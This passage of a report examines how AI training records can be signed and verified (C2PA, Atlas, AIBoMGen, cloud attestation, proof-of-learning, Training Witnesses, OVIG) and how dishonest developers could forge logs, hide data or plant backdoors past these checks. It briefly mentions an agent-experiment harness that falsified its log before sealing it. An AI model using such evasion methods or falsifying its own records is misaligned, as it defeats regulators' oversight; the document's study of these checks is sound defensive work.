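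Young and colleagues conclude that a general system for secure signing must protect the inputs as well as the key. On personal computers, they write, this may mean running parts of the application inside protected hardware and limiting which programs can request a signature. For a training run, the protected part would have to include the program that loads the data, the program that updates the weights and the hour counter. This is far more code than a signing program needs, so there are more places for a flaw. Researchers have also broken data-centre TEEs by physical attack.

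Even if a camera is secure all the way from sensor to signature, its owner can still photograph a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* therefore also checks the scene itself, by testing whether the subject was three-dimensional. The closest equivalent for a training record would be a measurement of the run, such as its electricity use, taken by equipment that the developer does not control.

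### Certification applies to a product, not to each use of it

Companies applying to C2PA's conformance programme describe their own product's security, including how the product creates and stores keys and prevents misuse. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relies largely on what applicants report, and that C2PA examines neither the source code nor how the product works. heise online's *Photo news* proposes that the companies behind the standard jointly check new firmware for gaps like Nikon's.

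However, even an excellent review of the Pixel camera app could not have shown who controlled a particular phone at a given time. C2PA does separate the product from the individual device to some extent, since a device's certificate may carry a lower level than the product's maximum. This helps when the certificate authority can tell that the device is less secure, which it couldn't in Buchanan's attack.

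A regulator could run into the same problem after certifying a logging program for AI training. Even if experts read every line of the program and approved it, their approval would not cover a run six months later in which the company's staff had modified the software that feeds the program its numbers. Engineers also restart and update machines during a long run, so the regulator could request a new attestation from each machine every hour. That would reveal a machine that had restarted with different software, but not one on which somebody had exploited a flaw in the approved software since it started.

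### Revocation depends on the verifier

A certificate authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, for example after a thief copies the key. The signature still verifies mathematically, so a validator must check for revocation separately. C2PA makes it optional for a validator to ask the authority online about a single certificate, because the request can reveal what someone is looking at. C2PA forbids the older method, in which the validator downloads a list of all revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that this is backwards, because downloading a whole list reveals less than asking about one certificate.

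Google's published verification software (2026) does not check online whether a certificate has been revoked, and its results note that it skipped this check. It does read any certificate status report that the signer has put in the manifest. But a signer can obtain that report when signing, before anyone has a reason to revoke the certificate, and a later revocation will not change the report.

This part of the problem is easy to solve for training records. A regulator inspecting a developer's files has little need to hide its interest from the certificate authority, so it can require an up-to-date revocation check and treat a skipped check as a failure. It would also have to keep its own software up to date, since INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48437* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes an error in how Adobe's open-source C2PA software validated certificates.

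It can be hard to decide which records to revoke. C2PA allows an authority to revoke a certificate from a given time onwards, so that signatures from before a theft remain valid. That would not have helped Nikon, because the flaw had been in the firmware since the first day of the service. Nikon told its users that the credentials on all their pictures from that period, including those taken by honest photographers, no longer counted as proof. A similar flaw in the signing hardware for AI training could invalidate months of honest logs, and repeating a run to replace them would be expensive.

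Google uses a separate key for each picture so that nobody can link two pictures from the same phone. This presumably also makes it hard to find and revoke all the certificates that a compromised phone has received. Training records don't need this kind of privacy, so each machine could keep one identity for the whole run.

A developer that holds its own key could also misuse revocation. If a signed test result later became embarrassing, the developer could report the key as stolen and disown the result. An independent timestamp showing that the result was signed well before the supposed theft would make that claim hard to believe.

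### Whom the extra cost deters

No system can rule out forgery completely, as heise online points out in its column on Nikon, but a system can still be useful. Anyone can change a photograph's ordinary metadata in seconds. To forge a Nikon credential, Horshack needed a camera with a certificate and some ingenuity, and a forger with a Pixel needs a security flaw in the phone. The $560,000 in prizes for attacks on the Pixel 10 gives a rough idea of what such flaws are worth. However, that is the price of finding the flaws. Once someone publishes working software, the next forger pays almost nothing, and the owner of one compromised phone could sign pictures for thousands of other people.

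Protected signing of training records would be a real obstacle to an outsider who wants to replace a checkpoint with a poisoned one. It would also hinder an employee who wants to improve a test score before a deadline but has no access to the signing machine. A large developer acting as a whole is much better placed to forge records. It has skilled engineers, months of time and physical possession of the hardware, and half a million dollars is little compared with the cost of a large training run. Young and colleagues rate signing in data centres as very secure, mainly because the administrators there "are motivated and can be trusted" to run the service properly, but if the developer is dishonest, those administrators work for the adversary.

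Even when a company can defeat its own signing hardware, the extra effort required deters some tampering. One person can change a number in an unprotected log and later call it a mistake. Defeating the hardware would probably take several specialists who knew they were helping to falsify records. Any of them might report it, and their messages and software could turn up in an investigation. This is more likely to restrain a company tempted to improve its figures a little than one that has already decided to hide a training run.

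## Signed training pipelines: Atlas and AIBoMGen

The camera and phone owners could forge pictures because they controlled the device that signed them. For training records, one remedy is to take the signing key away from the developer, and two research prototypes do this. Atlas, from Intel Labs, keeps the key inside protected hardware, which signs a record of each step in making a model. AIBoMGen, from Ghent University, gives the key to whoever runs the training computers and doesn't let developers run their own code on them.

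### How Atlas records a training run

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) begins with a company that pays a contractor to train its model. The contractor might skip steps to save money, or one of its employees might poison the data. The company and its customers want evidence that the contractor carried out each step as instructed.

Suppose the small company with 4,000 text files and three checkpoints rents its servers from such a contractor. A program called the attestation client runs alongside the training program and handles each step as follows:

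1. The client hashes every input and asks a verification service whether the hashes match the expected ones.
2. The step runs in a TEE, which measures the software it loads.
3. The client hashes the outputs and writes a record of the inputs, outputs, settings and software. The record also contains the hash of the earlier record for each input.
4. A key generated inside the TEE signs the record.
5. The client sends the signed record to a transparency log.

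The record of the step from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2 would look roughly like this:

R₂ = [H(W₁), H(data), H(W₂), m, H(R₁), H(R(data))]

s₂ = Sign(k, R₂)

Here m is the hardware's measurement of the software, and k is the key generated in the TEE. Atlas stores these records as C2PA manifests, so they form much the same chain as the one the company could sign for itself. The important differences are that the records include m and the key is in the TEE. These give a verifier who trusts the hardware evidence that the measured software produced W₂ from W₁ and the data. In the company's own chain, no hash showed that W₂ came from training W₁.

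To check a model, the verification service first checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the expected values. It then checks the TEE's attestations and finally traces the chain back as far as the verifier's policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs. One used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. The other used rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, built on models of about two billion parameters. Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time, mostly for writing manifests. On the company's 30-hour run, that would be less than 2.4 hours. Storing the results of earlier checks and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half.

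Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary and plan more extensive ones. They report no attempts to attack the system. The prototype relies on an Intel technology that protects the main processor and its memory, but most training of large models happens on accelerators. The team describes attestation for accelerators as limited and leaves training across many machines to future work. Frontier runs use accelerators across many machines, so the 8 per cent figure is a poor guide to the overhead Atlas would add to them.

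### Whom Atlas assumes to be honest

In Atlas's threat model, three kinds of participant may be dishonest: the contractors that run the computers, the hubs that distribute datasets and models, and the producers that create them. For example, a producer might leave something out of its list of inputs to evade regulation. Unlike VAMP, the earlier Microsoft design, Atlas is therefore meant to work even when the developer is dishonest.

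Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the verifiers, the model's users and the operators of the transparency service are honest. They also assume that the hardware and cryptography have no known flaws and that everyone manages their keys well. They exclude physical attacks on the hardware, side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from clues such as timing) and attempts to overload the network.

Leaving out physical attacks is a serious limitation, because a dishonest contractor has the servers in its own building, as does a developer with its own data centre. Excluding these attacks is more reasonable when a developer rents servers from an honest provider, since the developer's staff can't physically access the chips.

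A TEE can also miss attacks that need no physical access. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, point out that existing attestation systems for machine learning record only the TEE's starting configuration. These systems therefore share the weakness that Buchanan exploited on the Pixel phones. Atlas's client keeps monitoring the pipeline after it starts, but the client would have to detect the attack on its own.

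### Who runs the log

Spoczynski and colleagues expect both model vendors and independent parties to run transparency services. This conflicts with their threat model, in which a vendor may be dishonest when it trains its own models but is assumed to be honest if it also runs a transparency service.

A dishonest operator could do quite a lot. Atlas's log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. With four entries, e₁ to e₄, the calculation is:

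root = H(H(H(e₁), H(e₂)), H(H(e₃), H(e₄)))

The operator signs the root. To prove that e₃ is in the log, the operator supplies H(e₄) and H(H(e₁), H(e₂)), and the verifier recomputes the root from these and e₃. For a log with a million entries, such a proof needs only about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

The operator can mislead verifiers who never compare roots with each other. It could show customers one tree and the regulator another that omits an embarrassing run, and every proof from either tree would succeed. After an accident, it could also replace the log with one containing invented entries, as long as nobody outside had kept an old root.

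The usual defence is a witness, an outside organisation that records the last root it saw. It signs a new root only after receiving proof that the new root extends the old one. A verifier who accepts only roots signed by witnesses can be fairly sure of seeing the same log as everyone else, unless the witnesses collude with the operator.

Atlas's prototype extends Rekor, the log software of the Sigstore signing service. Purdue University runs a monitor that checks that Sigstore's public log remains append-only, according to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*. A developer running a private copy would have to find its own witnesses to make this check. Intel Labs' *atlas transparency log*, a separate program, can produce the proofs they would need, but the proofs offer protection only if an outsider requests them and keeps the results.

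A regulator could require developers to use a public log. One such log, Rekor, would reveal little about a model, because it stores a manifest's hash, signature and certificate but not the manifest itself. Developers would have to keep their manifests, and if one were lost, its log entry would show only that some signed record had existed. The regulator should therefore collect the manifests as well. Monitors and witnesses can't tell whether an entry was true when the developer submitted it.

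### Does the log expose undeclared inputs?

Spoczynski and colleagues write that the log enables "detection of undeclared dependencies or intentional omissions". This is true of some omissions. If the company prepares its 4,000 files in Atlas and then withholds the record of that step, a verifier who follows the chain will find it broken, because the record for checkpoint 1 contains a hash of the missing record.

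Suppose the training program downloads another 1,000 files while it runs. The prototype gets its list of inputs from Kubeflow, which runs the steps of a pipeline in order and records the files each step uses. If the program doesn't report the download to Kubeflow, the extra files will probably be missing from the record, even though the chain looks complete. Only someone who reads the program or watches its network traffic is likely to notice. Since m identifies the program, a verifier can at least insist on a version that an expert has read.

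As with the signed checkpoints, the company could also start a recorded run from weights it had trained elsewhere. A strict verifier could catch this by requiring the chain to go back to the random initial weights.

That policy would still not catch a company that secretly trained a large model and used it to write the 4,000 text files on which the smaller model was trained. This technique, called distillation, can give the smaller model much of the larger one's ability. Every file would have a correct hash, and every recorded step would have happened, but the log would show only a small model trained on some text, with no record of the large model's training.

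Developers also leave out inputs by accident, as *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) found in 714 public projects. These projects used Data Version Control (DVC), a tool in which developers list the inputs of each pipeline stage. If none of the listed inputs has changed, DVC reuses the stage's earlier result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 successive changes to the projects and looked for cases in which DVC would reuse a result even though unlisted code or settings had changed.

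This happened in 3.3 per cent of the changes and affected 31 per cent of the projects. The researchers examined 40 cases by hand and confirmed the missing input in 36. Evaluation stages were the most exposed, so a developer could sign a test score in good faith after the code that produced it had changed.

They also built a release gate, a program that checks signed evidence before a model goes out, and tested it on nine kinds of manipulation or error. It blocked all but one, an input that nobody had declared. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla had more success with a program that searched the code for imported files and added them to the list, which reduced the share of changes with outdated results from 3.3 to 0.4 per cent. This supports Atlas's choice to record inputs automatically, at least for honest developers. A dishonest developer could hide an input from such a search, for instance by writing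 code that works out which file to load only when it runs.

### The released tool returns the key to the developer

In 2025 Intel Labs also released Atlas CLI, a public tool that writes C2PA manifests for datasets, models, software and evaluation results. It omits several of the research design's protections unless the user adds them.

Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI User Guide* says users must generate and manage their own signing keys. TEE support is optional, and users choose where to store the manifests, which can be a folder on their own computer. *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance*, by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, explains that the tool signs after a process such as fine-tuning has finished. The research paper had argued for recording changes close to where they happen instead of adding records to a finished model.

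A developer that uses the tool without a TEE and stores its own manifests still has only a chain that it signed itself. The files would look much like those from the full design, so a verifier should check who generated the key and where the log is. Allowing this is reasonable in a tool meant to help cooperative engineers keep track of their models. Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI*, the project's description at version 0.3.0, still warns that the code is unstable and not for production.

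### AIBoMGen makes the platform the signer

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach and uses no TEE. The platform that trains the model also writes and signs the model's AI bill of materials. *AIBoMGen* describes this platform as a neutral third party.

A developer sends the platform a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the data). A worker program trains the model in an isolated container and notes the software and hardware it used. Then it hashes the inputs and outputs, signs an in-toto record of the job, and produces a signed bill of materials in CycloneDX format. Only the platform can write to the results store. A verifier can upload a bill of materials or a model file, and the platform checks the signature or compares the hash.

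AIBoMGen runs only training programs that the platform's operators have approved, so the developer cannot run its own code there. Otherwise, code running beside the worker could falsify the record before the worker signed it, just as the harness in the agent experiments falsified its log before sealing it.

The ban is hard to enforce completely because a model file can itself contain code. Keras, a common model format, has a "Lambda layer" that can run arbitrary code when a program loads the file. The platform uses Keras's safe loading mode and confines the job to its container, but Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that someone who got past both protections could compromise the process.

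The paper's abstract reports that AIBoMGen "reliably detects unauthorized modifications to all artifacts". Its security section supports this with an analysis of possible attacks and defences, but gives no number of attempts or success rate. In *De "voedingswaarde" van AI*, a summary of the thesis behind the project, Vandendriessche also reports that the records withstood attempts at manipulation, again without figures. Attacks made before signing, such as breaking out of the container or finding a flaw in the worker, are harder to detect than changes to a finished file, and the paper lists them as remaining risks. It also says that the platform would not detect a poisoned dataset in a valid format.

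On a machine with a consumer graphics card, AIBoMGen took about 0.4 seconds to produce the bill of materials, however long training lasted. That added 3 per cent to a 5-epoch job that took 13 seconds, and less than 0.2 per cent to a 100-epoch job that took almost four minutes. The experiment did not compare these jobs with the same training outside the platform, so it doesn't show whether the locked-down system slows training itself. Hashing would also take longer for a frontier model, because its checkpoints are far larger.

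AIBoMGen's main drawback is that it limits how people can train models. The prototype supports only classification (sorting items into categories) and regression (predicting numbers) on tables and images, and only with the TensorFlow software framework. Anyone who wants to try a new training method must first persuade the operators to add it.

The platform also signs everything with a single key. A thief who copied it could forge a record for any customer, and revoking the key would cast doubt on every genuine record, as happened to Nikon's photographers. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a later version could let each approved organisation hold its own signing key. This would limit the damage from a theft, but the developer would again be the signer unless the platform added its own signature.

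AIBoMGen records every job but lets the developer decide which records to publish, so a developer could show a verifier only its best model. The platform could reveal that records were withheld by publishing the number of jobs each developer had run. AIBoMGen does not yet link records from different jobs, so if a developer uploads a model as a starting point, the record contains that model's hash but not its history.

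The table applies the six questions to Atlas's research design, the released tool without its optional protections, and AIBoMGen.

| Question | Atlas as designed | Atlas CLI without a TEE or public log | AIBoMGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Hashes and signature | Hashes and signature | Hashes and signature |
| Origin | A key made in a TEE | The developer | The platform |
| Time | Order of entries in the log | The developer's word | The platform's word |
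| Truth | Measured software made these outputs, if the TEE is secure | The developer's word | The platform's word that it ran the job |
| Completeness | Steps inside the pipeline | Steps the developer signs | Jobs on the platform, if the developer publishes them |
| Validity | No | No | No |

The file format has little effect on these answers. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes in-toto records, signed through Sigstore, that cover much the same facts: data, code, settings, type of accelerator, and start and end times. A verifier would still need to know who controlled the program that wrote the records. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, argue that in-toto and similar systems move trust from the model to whoever vouches for it. In their example, an attacker takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model that still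 has a valid chain of signatures.

### Could a cloud provider sign for a frontier developer?

Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a platform like theirs could run on cloud infrastructure with backing from a government consumer protection agency. Cloud providers are obvious candidates to sign the records because they already run the machines on which many developers train. But frontier developers could hardly accept AIBoMGen's terms, because they write their own training software, often change it during a run, and treat it as a trade secret.

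A provider could sign a narrower statement without seeing the software. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) finds that providers can probably use data they already have to tell how much computing a customer's job used and whether it was training a large model or running a finished one. They cannot check most other details without looking at confidential code or data, though TEEs might one day let customers prove some of them.

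A signed statement of computing use would be valuable even without those details. If a developer rents 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, the provider can sign for 720,000 accelerator hours, a figure it needs for the bill anyway. If the developer declared only 72,000 hours, it would have to explain the difference. Providers may have their own reasons to offer such statements. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that they may want to show which models customers trained on their chips, as evidence that nobody is using the chips for large unreported runs.

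The provider can also supplement a system like Atlas by signing a statement of the number of chips and hours used, while the TEE signs a record of the software and files. A developer that wanted to understate a run would have to defeat the TEE and also get the provider to falsify its statement. An in-toto layout could require both signatures before a verifier accepts the record. Neither signature would cover computing that the developer rented elsewhere, so a regulator would need statements from every provider and a way to identify them all.

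This arrangement is weaker when the provider has a financial interest in the developer. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, and Microsoft has done the same for OpenAI. Such a provider could lose money as both an investor and a supplier if a regulator stopped a training run. For the same reason, accountants generally may not own shares in the companies they audit. Even a provider with no shares might hesitate to report one of its largest customers.

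A signature from a provider with a conflict of interest is still stronger evidence than the developer's alone. Employees of both companies would have to cooperate to falsify the record, and the provider would risk its reputation with thousands of other customers to protect one. Some providers also compete with their customers, as Google does with Anthropic. This gives Google less reason to hide a violation, but it also gives Anthropic a strong reason not to let Google inspect its code. A statement limited to chips and hours suits that relationship fairly well.

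The arrangement fails when the developer owns the data centre. Google trains its Gemini models on its own machines, so a signature from its cloud division would still be Google's signature. Keeping the division's staff and keys separate could stop a research team from altering records by itself, but it would not stop Google's management from deceiving a regulator. For an independent signature, the regulator would need an outside organisation to run the signing service and the log, and to count the chips in use with its own equipment in the building. The developer's technicians would still have physical access to everything else there, including the chips, and Atlas assumes that nobody will tamper with the chips' TEEs.

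## Training records that can be checked by repeating part of the run

A regulator that doesn't trust a developer's chips, software or signing key can still repeat part of the training on other machines and compare the result with the developer's record. Unlike a signature, the repeated run gives the regulator evidence that the developer didn't produce.

Replay is possible because training is a calculation. At step i, in the simplest method, the program takes the current weights Wᵢ and a batch of data dᵢ and computes

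Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ − η∇L(Wᵢ, dᵢ)

Here L is the model's error on the batch, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the learning rate. Most large runs use a more complex rule that also keeps running averages of past gradients, called the optimiser state. The program also makes random choices, such as the order of the data, but a recorded seed makes them repeatable. Anyone with the same weights, data, settings and optimiser state should therefore get almost the same result.

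Take the small company whose 3,000-step run produced three checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. A replay would go like this:

1. The company publishes commitments to its checkpoints, its data and the order in which the program used the data.
2. The verifier picks a segment at random, say from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2.
3. The company hands over both checkpoints, the data, the code and the settings, and the verifier compares them with the commitments.
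4. The verifier trains from checkpoint 1 for 1,000 steps and compares the result with checkpoint 2.

If the company had declared 4,000 files but trained on 5,000, the replay would probably end at noticeably different weights. The company has to publish the commitments before it learns which segment the verifier will pick, because otherwise it could invent all the other segments.

This replay takes 80 accelerator hours, a third of the whole run. More frequent checkpoints would shorten the segments, but each checkpoint needs at least as much storage as the model. A regulator could not realistically repeat every training run in full. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did so would spend as much on computing as all the developers together.

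### Why two honest runs end at different weights

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the other 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

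An accelerator adds up thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip and on how the software divides the work. A different order can change how the sum is rounded, and these small differences feed into the next step. Engineers can sometimes avoid the differences on identical machines, and one short experiment described below gave exactly the same results twice. A verifier with different chips usually has to accept a near match.

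Choi and colleagues define how near it must be. Let Ŵᵢ be the verifier's result for a segment that the developer says ended at Wᵢ. The error is the distance between the two, divided by the average distance that they moved from the starting checkpoint:

e = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Hardware noise makes e vary between runs, so a segment is called (ε, δ)-reproducible if e is below the tolerance ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. If both results are 10 units from the starting point and 0.2 units from each other, e is 0.2/10 = 0.02, and the segment passes at a tolerance of 0.05. Honest developers will fail the check if the tolerance is too tight, and a false record can pass if it is too loose.

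### The first records, and how forgers beat them

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of record. It was meant to help the owner of a stolen model show who had trained it, and to let a company check training it had outsourced. The developer logs checkpoints, the data in each batch and the settings. To save computing, the verifier repeats only the parts of training that changed the weights most, because a forged record is likely to contain sudden jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as training the model.

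Later that year Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, described false records that passed the check and took less computation to produce than training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack depended on settings that a careful verifier could change, but also demonstrated attacks that needed even less computation and worked across settings. They traced the weakness to the tolerance for noise and to the rule about large changes, which lets a forger influence what the verifier repeats. They argued that a provably robust check of this kind requires a better theory of how neural networks learn.

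The forger in these papers wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer that is hiding something from a regulator may be willing to spend more than an honest run would cost, so Choi and colleagues set out to stop any forgery that is computationally feasible. They derive the random seed s from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

In this formula, d₁ to dₐ are the items of data and r is a short number that the developer chooses. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. If the developer alters one item, the seed changes and the data comes in a completely different order. The developer therefore doesn't know what the weights will be when each item is used, and cannot easily design data to push them towards a chosen result.

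Choi and colleagues also use a test that needs less computing. Language models do slightly better on text they have just trained on, and the effect fades. A verifier can look for this effect at every checkpoint. Together with the seed check, this takes about 1.3 per cent of the computing used in the original training run. The test reveals data that the developer claimed to use but skipped, but it can't reveal secret additions, because the verifier doesn't know which text to try.

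Repeating a segment of a training run can reveal data left out of the training record. In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, this exposed additions of 50 per cent more data from the same source and 5 per cent more from a different source. The verifier still has to choose a segment to which data was added. Choi and colleagues say their methods would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and cannot yet detect an inserted backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

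They also exclude reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, because those attempts are generated during training and their order cannot be fixed in advance. This is a serious gap, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The verifier must also see the data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the check on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

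### Training Witnesses: replay on the developer's own machines

A verifier usually has far less hardware than the developer, so *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a program that does the replaying on the developer's own machines. It runs beside the training program, records every step and replays about 1 per cent of the steps as it goes. The verifier checks only the finished record, called a tape. Liu and Sharma want readers of research papers to be able to trust reported training runs, and they have opened a public leaderboard for certified runs.

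**The hash chain.** The first entry on the tape contains a one-time number for the run and hashes of the starting weights and of the program that updates them. Each later entry has roughly this form:

τᵢ = (uᵢ, H(τᵢ₋₁), vkᵢ₊₁, σᵢ)

In entry i, uᵢ describes the step, vkᵢ₊₁ is the public key for the next entry, and σᵢ is the signature. Each private key signs one entry and then expires, so a thief who copies the current key can't use it to rewrite earlier entries.

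Storing the full weights at every step would take far too much space, so Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q and put a hash of the product θQ on the tape. If each row of θ has 1,000 weights and Q has 10 columns, each row shrinks from 1,000 numbers to 10. Almost any change to the weights changes the product. A change δ to one row goes undetected only if δQ = 0, and Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must alter at least 11 weights in that row, one more than the number of columns. Any 10 rows of Q are linearly independent, so the effects of changing 10 or fewer weights cannot cancel out.

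The program records the projection before and after each step, along with hashes of the data and the optimiser state. It then computes a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 from these entries and a secret. If the number is 0.01 or less, the program repeats the step, compares the new projection and the whole optimiser state with the recorded ones, and checks one randomly chosen weight. The developer must commit to the result of a step before learning whether the program will repeat the step.

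A verifier can also use the tape to check whether a given passage was in the training data. The program hashes every short run of tokens (words or parts of words), so the verifier can hash the passage in the same way and search for matches. An outside tester could use this to check whether the developer had trained the model on the test questions, but the search would miss paraphrased questions because their hashes would be different. The program also measures the size of the update program, since a developer could otherwise hide training data inside it.

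### What Liu and Sharma prove, and what they tested

By the soundness theorem, the chance that a tape with k false steps passes is at most εᵏ, where ε is the greatest chance that a single false step escapes detection. If replaying a false step always exposes it, ε is 1 − p, where p is the share of steps that the program repeats. If p is 1 per cent, ε is 0.99.

The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee when a change affects only the weights and not the projection, because the replay can then expose the change only through the one weight chosen at random. If the model has N weights and the change alters G of them, the proven chance of detection at each false step is pG/N. For a change to 11 weights in a model with 100 million, that is about one in 900 million. Changing 11 weights might do little to the model, but even a change to half of the model's weights would have only a 0.5 per cent chance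 of detection at each false step.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model so that it behaved differently on chosen texts while its projection stayed the same. The projection exposed every altered model they report, and they could make only small alterations without damaging the model's ordinary behaviour. This is good evidence that one method of attack fails on one small model, but a developer with more time might find a better method.

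They also replaced, added and removed training data while the program repeated 1 per cent of steps. The detection rate matched their theory almost exactly, and detection was almost certain for the amounts of data that had been effective for poisoning a model in earlier research. But they spread the tampering evenly over the run, which gives random checks the best chance of finding it.

The trials covered models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest, with 2.02 billion, took up to 19 per cent longer and used up to 11 per cent more memory. At that rate, the company's 30-hour run would take up to 5.7 hours longer. The overhead stays this low because the program copies the optimiser state in the background and waits for the copy only when it has to repeat a step. These measurements come from two accelerators and 100 million tokens. A frontier run uses thousands of accelerators,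 so 19 per cent more computing would be expensive.

### The program that the developer must not alter

The signing program runs on a computer that the developer controls, and its key is not in a security chip. Liu and Sharma use white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that even someone who can read all of it cannot extract the key. They also assume that the developer can't change the program, lift out its code or imitate its behaviour. That is a lot to assume about software alone, since the owner of a Pixel phone could make it sign a false picture even though the key stayed inside a security chip.

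If a developer broke the program, it could produce a valid tape for a run that never happened. Replays would not protect against this, because the same program runs them and reports the results. Liu and Sharma call their protection of the surrounding Python code "best-effort" and say they have not had a full professional security audit. They asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a tape, and it had not succeeded after eight hours, but this is weak evidence that the program would withstand an attack by a frontier developer.

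Their formal proofs assume stronger protection, such as a cryptographic proof that the signing program ran unaltered, but they measured the low overhead with the scrambled program. A regulator could rely less on the program by repeating a few of the challenged steps on its own machines. The developer would have to keep the full weights for those steps, because the tape contains only hashes of the weights' projections.

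The verifier also needs the starting weights, but the tape doesn't record where they came from. As with Atlas, a developer could therefore start from a model it had trained elsewhere. The rules count an abandoned run as a failure so that a developer can't keep restarting until the checks happen to miss its false steps. Large runs crash quite often, so a regulator would need a way to tell a crash from a run the developer chose to abandon.

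Training Witnesses records data as the program uses it and doesn't need the data order in advance, so it could probably cover the weight updates in reinforcement learning. It would not show that the scores used to compute those updates were genuine unless the record also covered the program that produced the scores.

### OVIG: replay by a committee

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has outsiders repeat part of the training. Its example is a customer who pays a contractor to adapt an existing model. The customer publishes the starting model, data, seeds and settings. The contractor trains the model, saving its state at intervals of, for example, 2,000 steps, and publishes commitments on a blockchain. A random number that nobody could have known in advance then selects some of the intervals, and a committee repeats the training between those saves.

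The committee compares gradients instead of weights. It computes the gradient on the same batch at its own endpoint and at the contractor's, then looks at the whole range of differences, because an average could hide a large deviation in a few places. To set the tolerance, Su and colleagues ran honest training on ten types of accelerator from Nvidia and AMD, recorded the largest differences and tripled them. A tolerance set on one dataset wrongly rejected up to 1.1 per cent of honest intervals on another.

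In the intervals that the committee repeated, OVIG caught every shortcut tested, such as skipping a tenth of each batch or secretly using lower-precision arithmetic. Another test simulated a contractor who knows the tolerance and pushes the model as far towards chosen wrong answers as the tolerance allows. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, this changed 86 per cent of the targeted answers without a check and none under OVIG. A distance check on the weights, like the one in proof-of-learning, let all of these changes through when the intervals were 2,000 steps long.

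Such tampering is hard to detect from ordinary test scores. In one experiment, Su and colleagues changed an image classifier's answers on ten targeted images, and its overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent.

OVIG would add an estimated 14.3 per cent to the computing for a run of a million steps in which the committee repeats 5 per cent of the intervals. This estimate is for training 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, and it leaves out the computing needed to set the tolerance. An older method, which logs rounding decisions so that the replay matches exactly, had 4.75 times the verification overhead of OVIG and needed more than a thousand times as much storage.

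OVIG needs an honest majority on the committee, and its members see the data. A frontier developer is unlikely to agree to that unless the committee works inside a secure facility. The verifier also needs a lot of hardware. If a developer uses 10,000 accelerators for 90 days, repeating 1 per cent of the run takes 216,000 accelerator hours, or nine days on 1,000 accelerators. Choi and colleagues suggest that a verifier could ask the developer to repeat a chosen segment and save checkpoints more often, then choose a shorter segment between those checkpoints, and continue until the segment is short enough for the verifier to repeat.

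### How many false steps will random checks catch?

Suppose the verifier checks each step with probability p, independently of the others, and a check always exposes a false step. One false step escapes with probability 1 − p, and k false steps all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False steps (k) | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
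| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance of detection depends on the number of false steps and the share of steps checked, not on the length of the run. A verifier who checks 1 per cent of steps at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of 500 false steps, whether the run has 3,000 steps or 3 million. Random checks are therefore very good at exposing a developer that used a different dataset throughout or invented most of the log.

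Repeating a small random sample of steps is unlikely to expose a small change. If five steps are false, a check of 1 per cent of all steps will miss all five about 95 times in 100. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, the verifier would have to repeat 45 per cent of the steps, which takes nearly half the computation of the original run.

A few steps may be enough to do harm. Liu and Sharma cite research by Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays roughly constant as models grow. Larger models usually train on larger batches, so the same examples fit into fewer steps. In the GPT-2 experiments, each batch held about 490,000 tokens, enough for several hundred documents. It is less clear whether a model would reliably learn a backdoor from so few steps. A developer that repeated the examples to make sure would be more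 likely to be caught.

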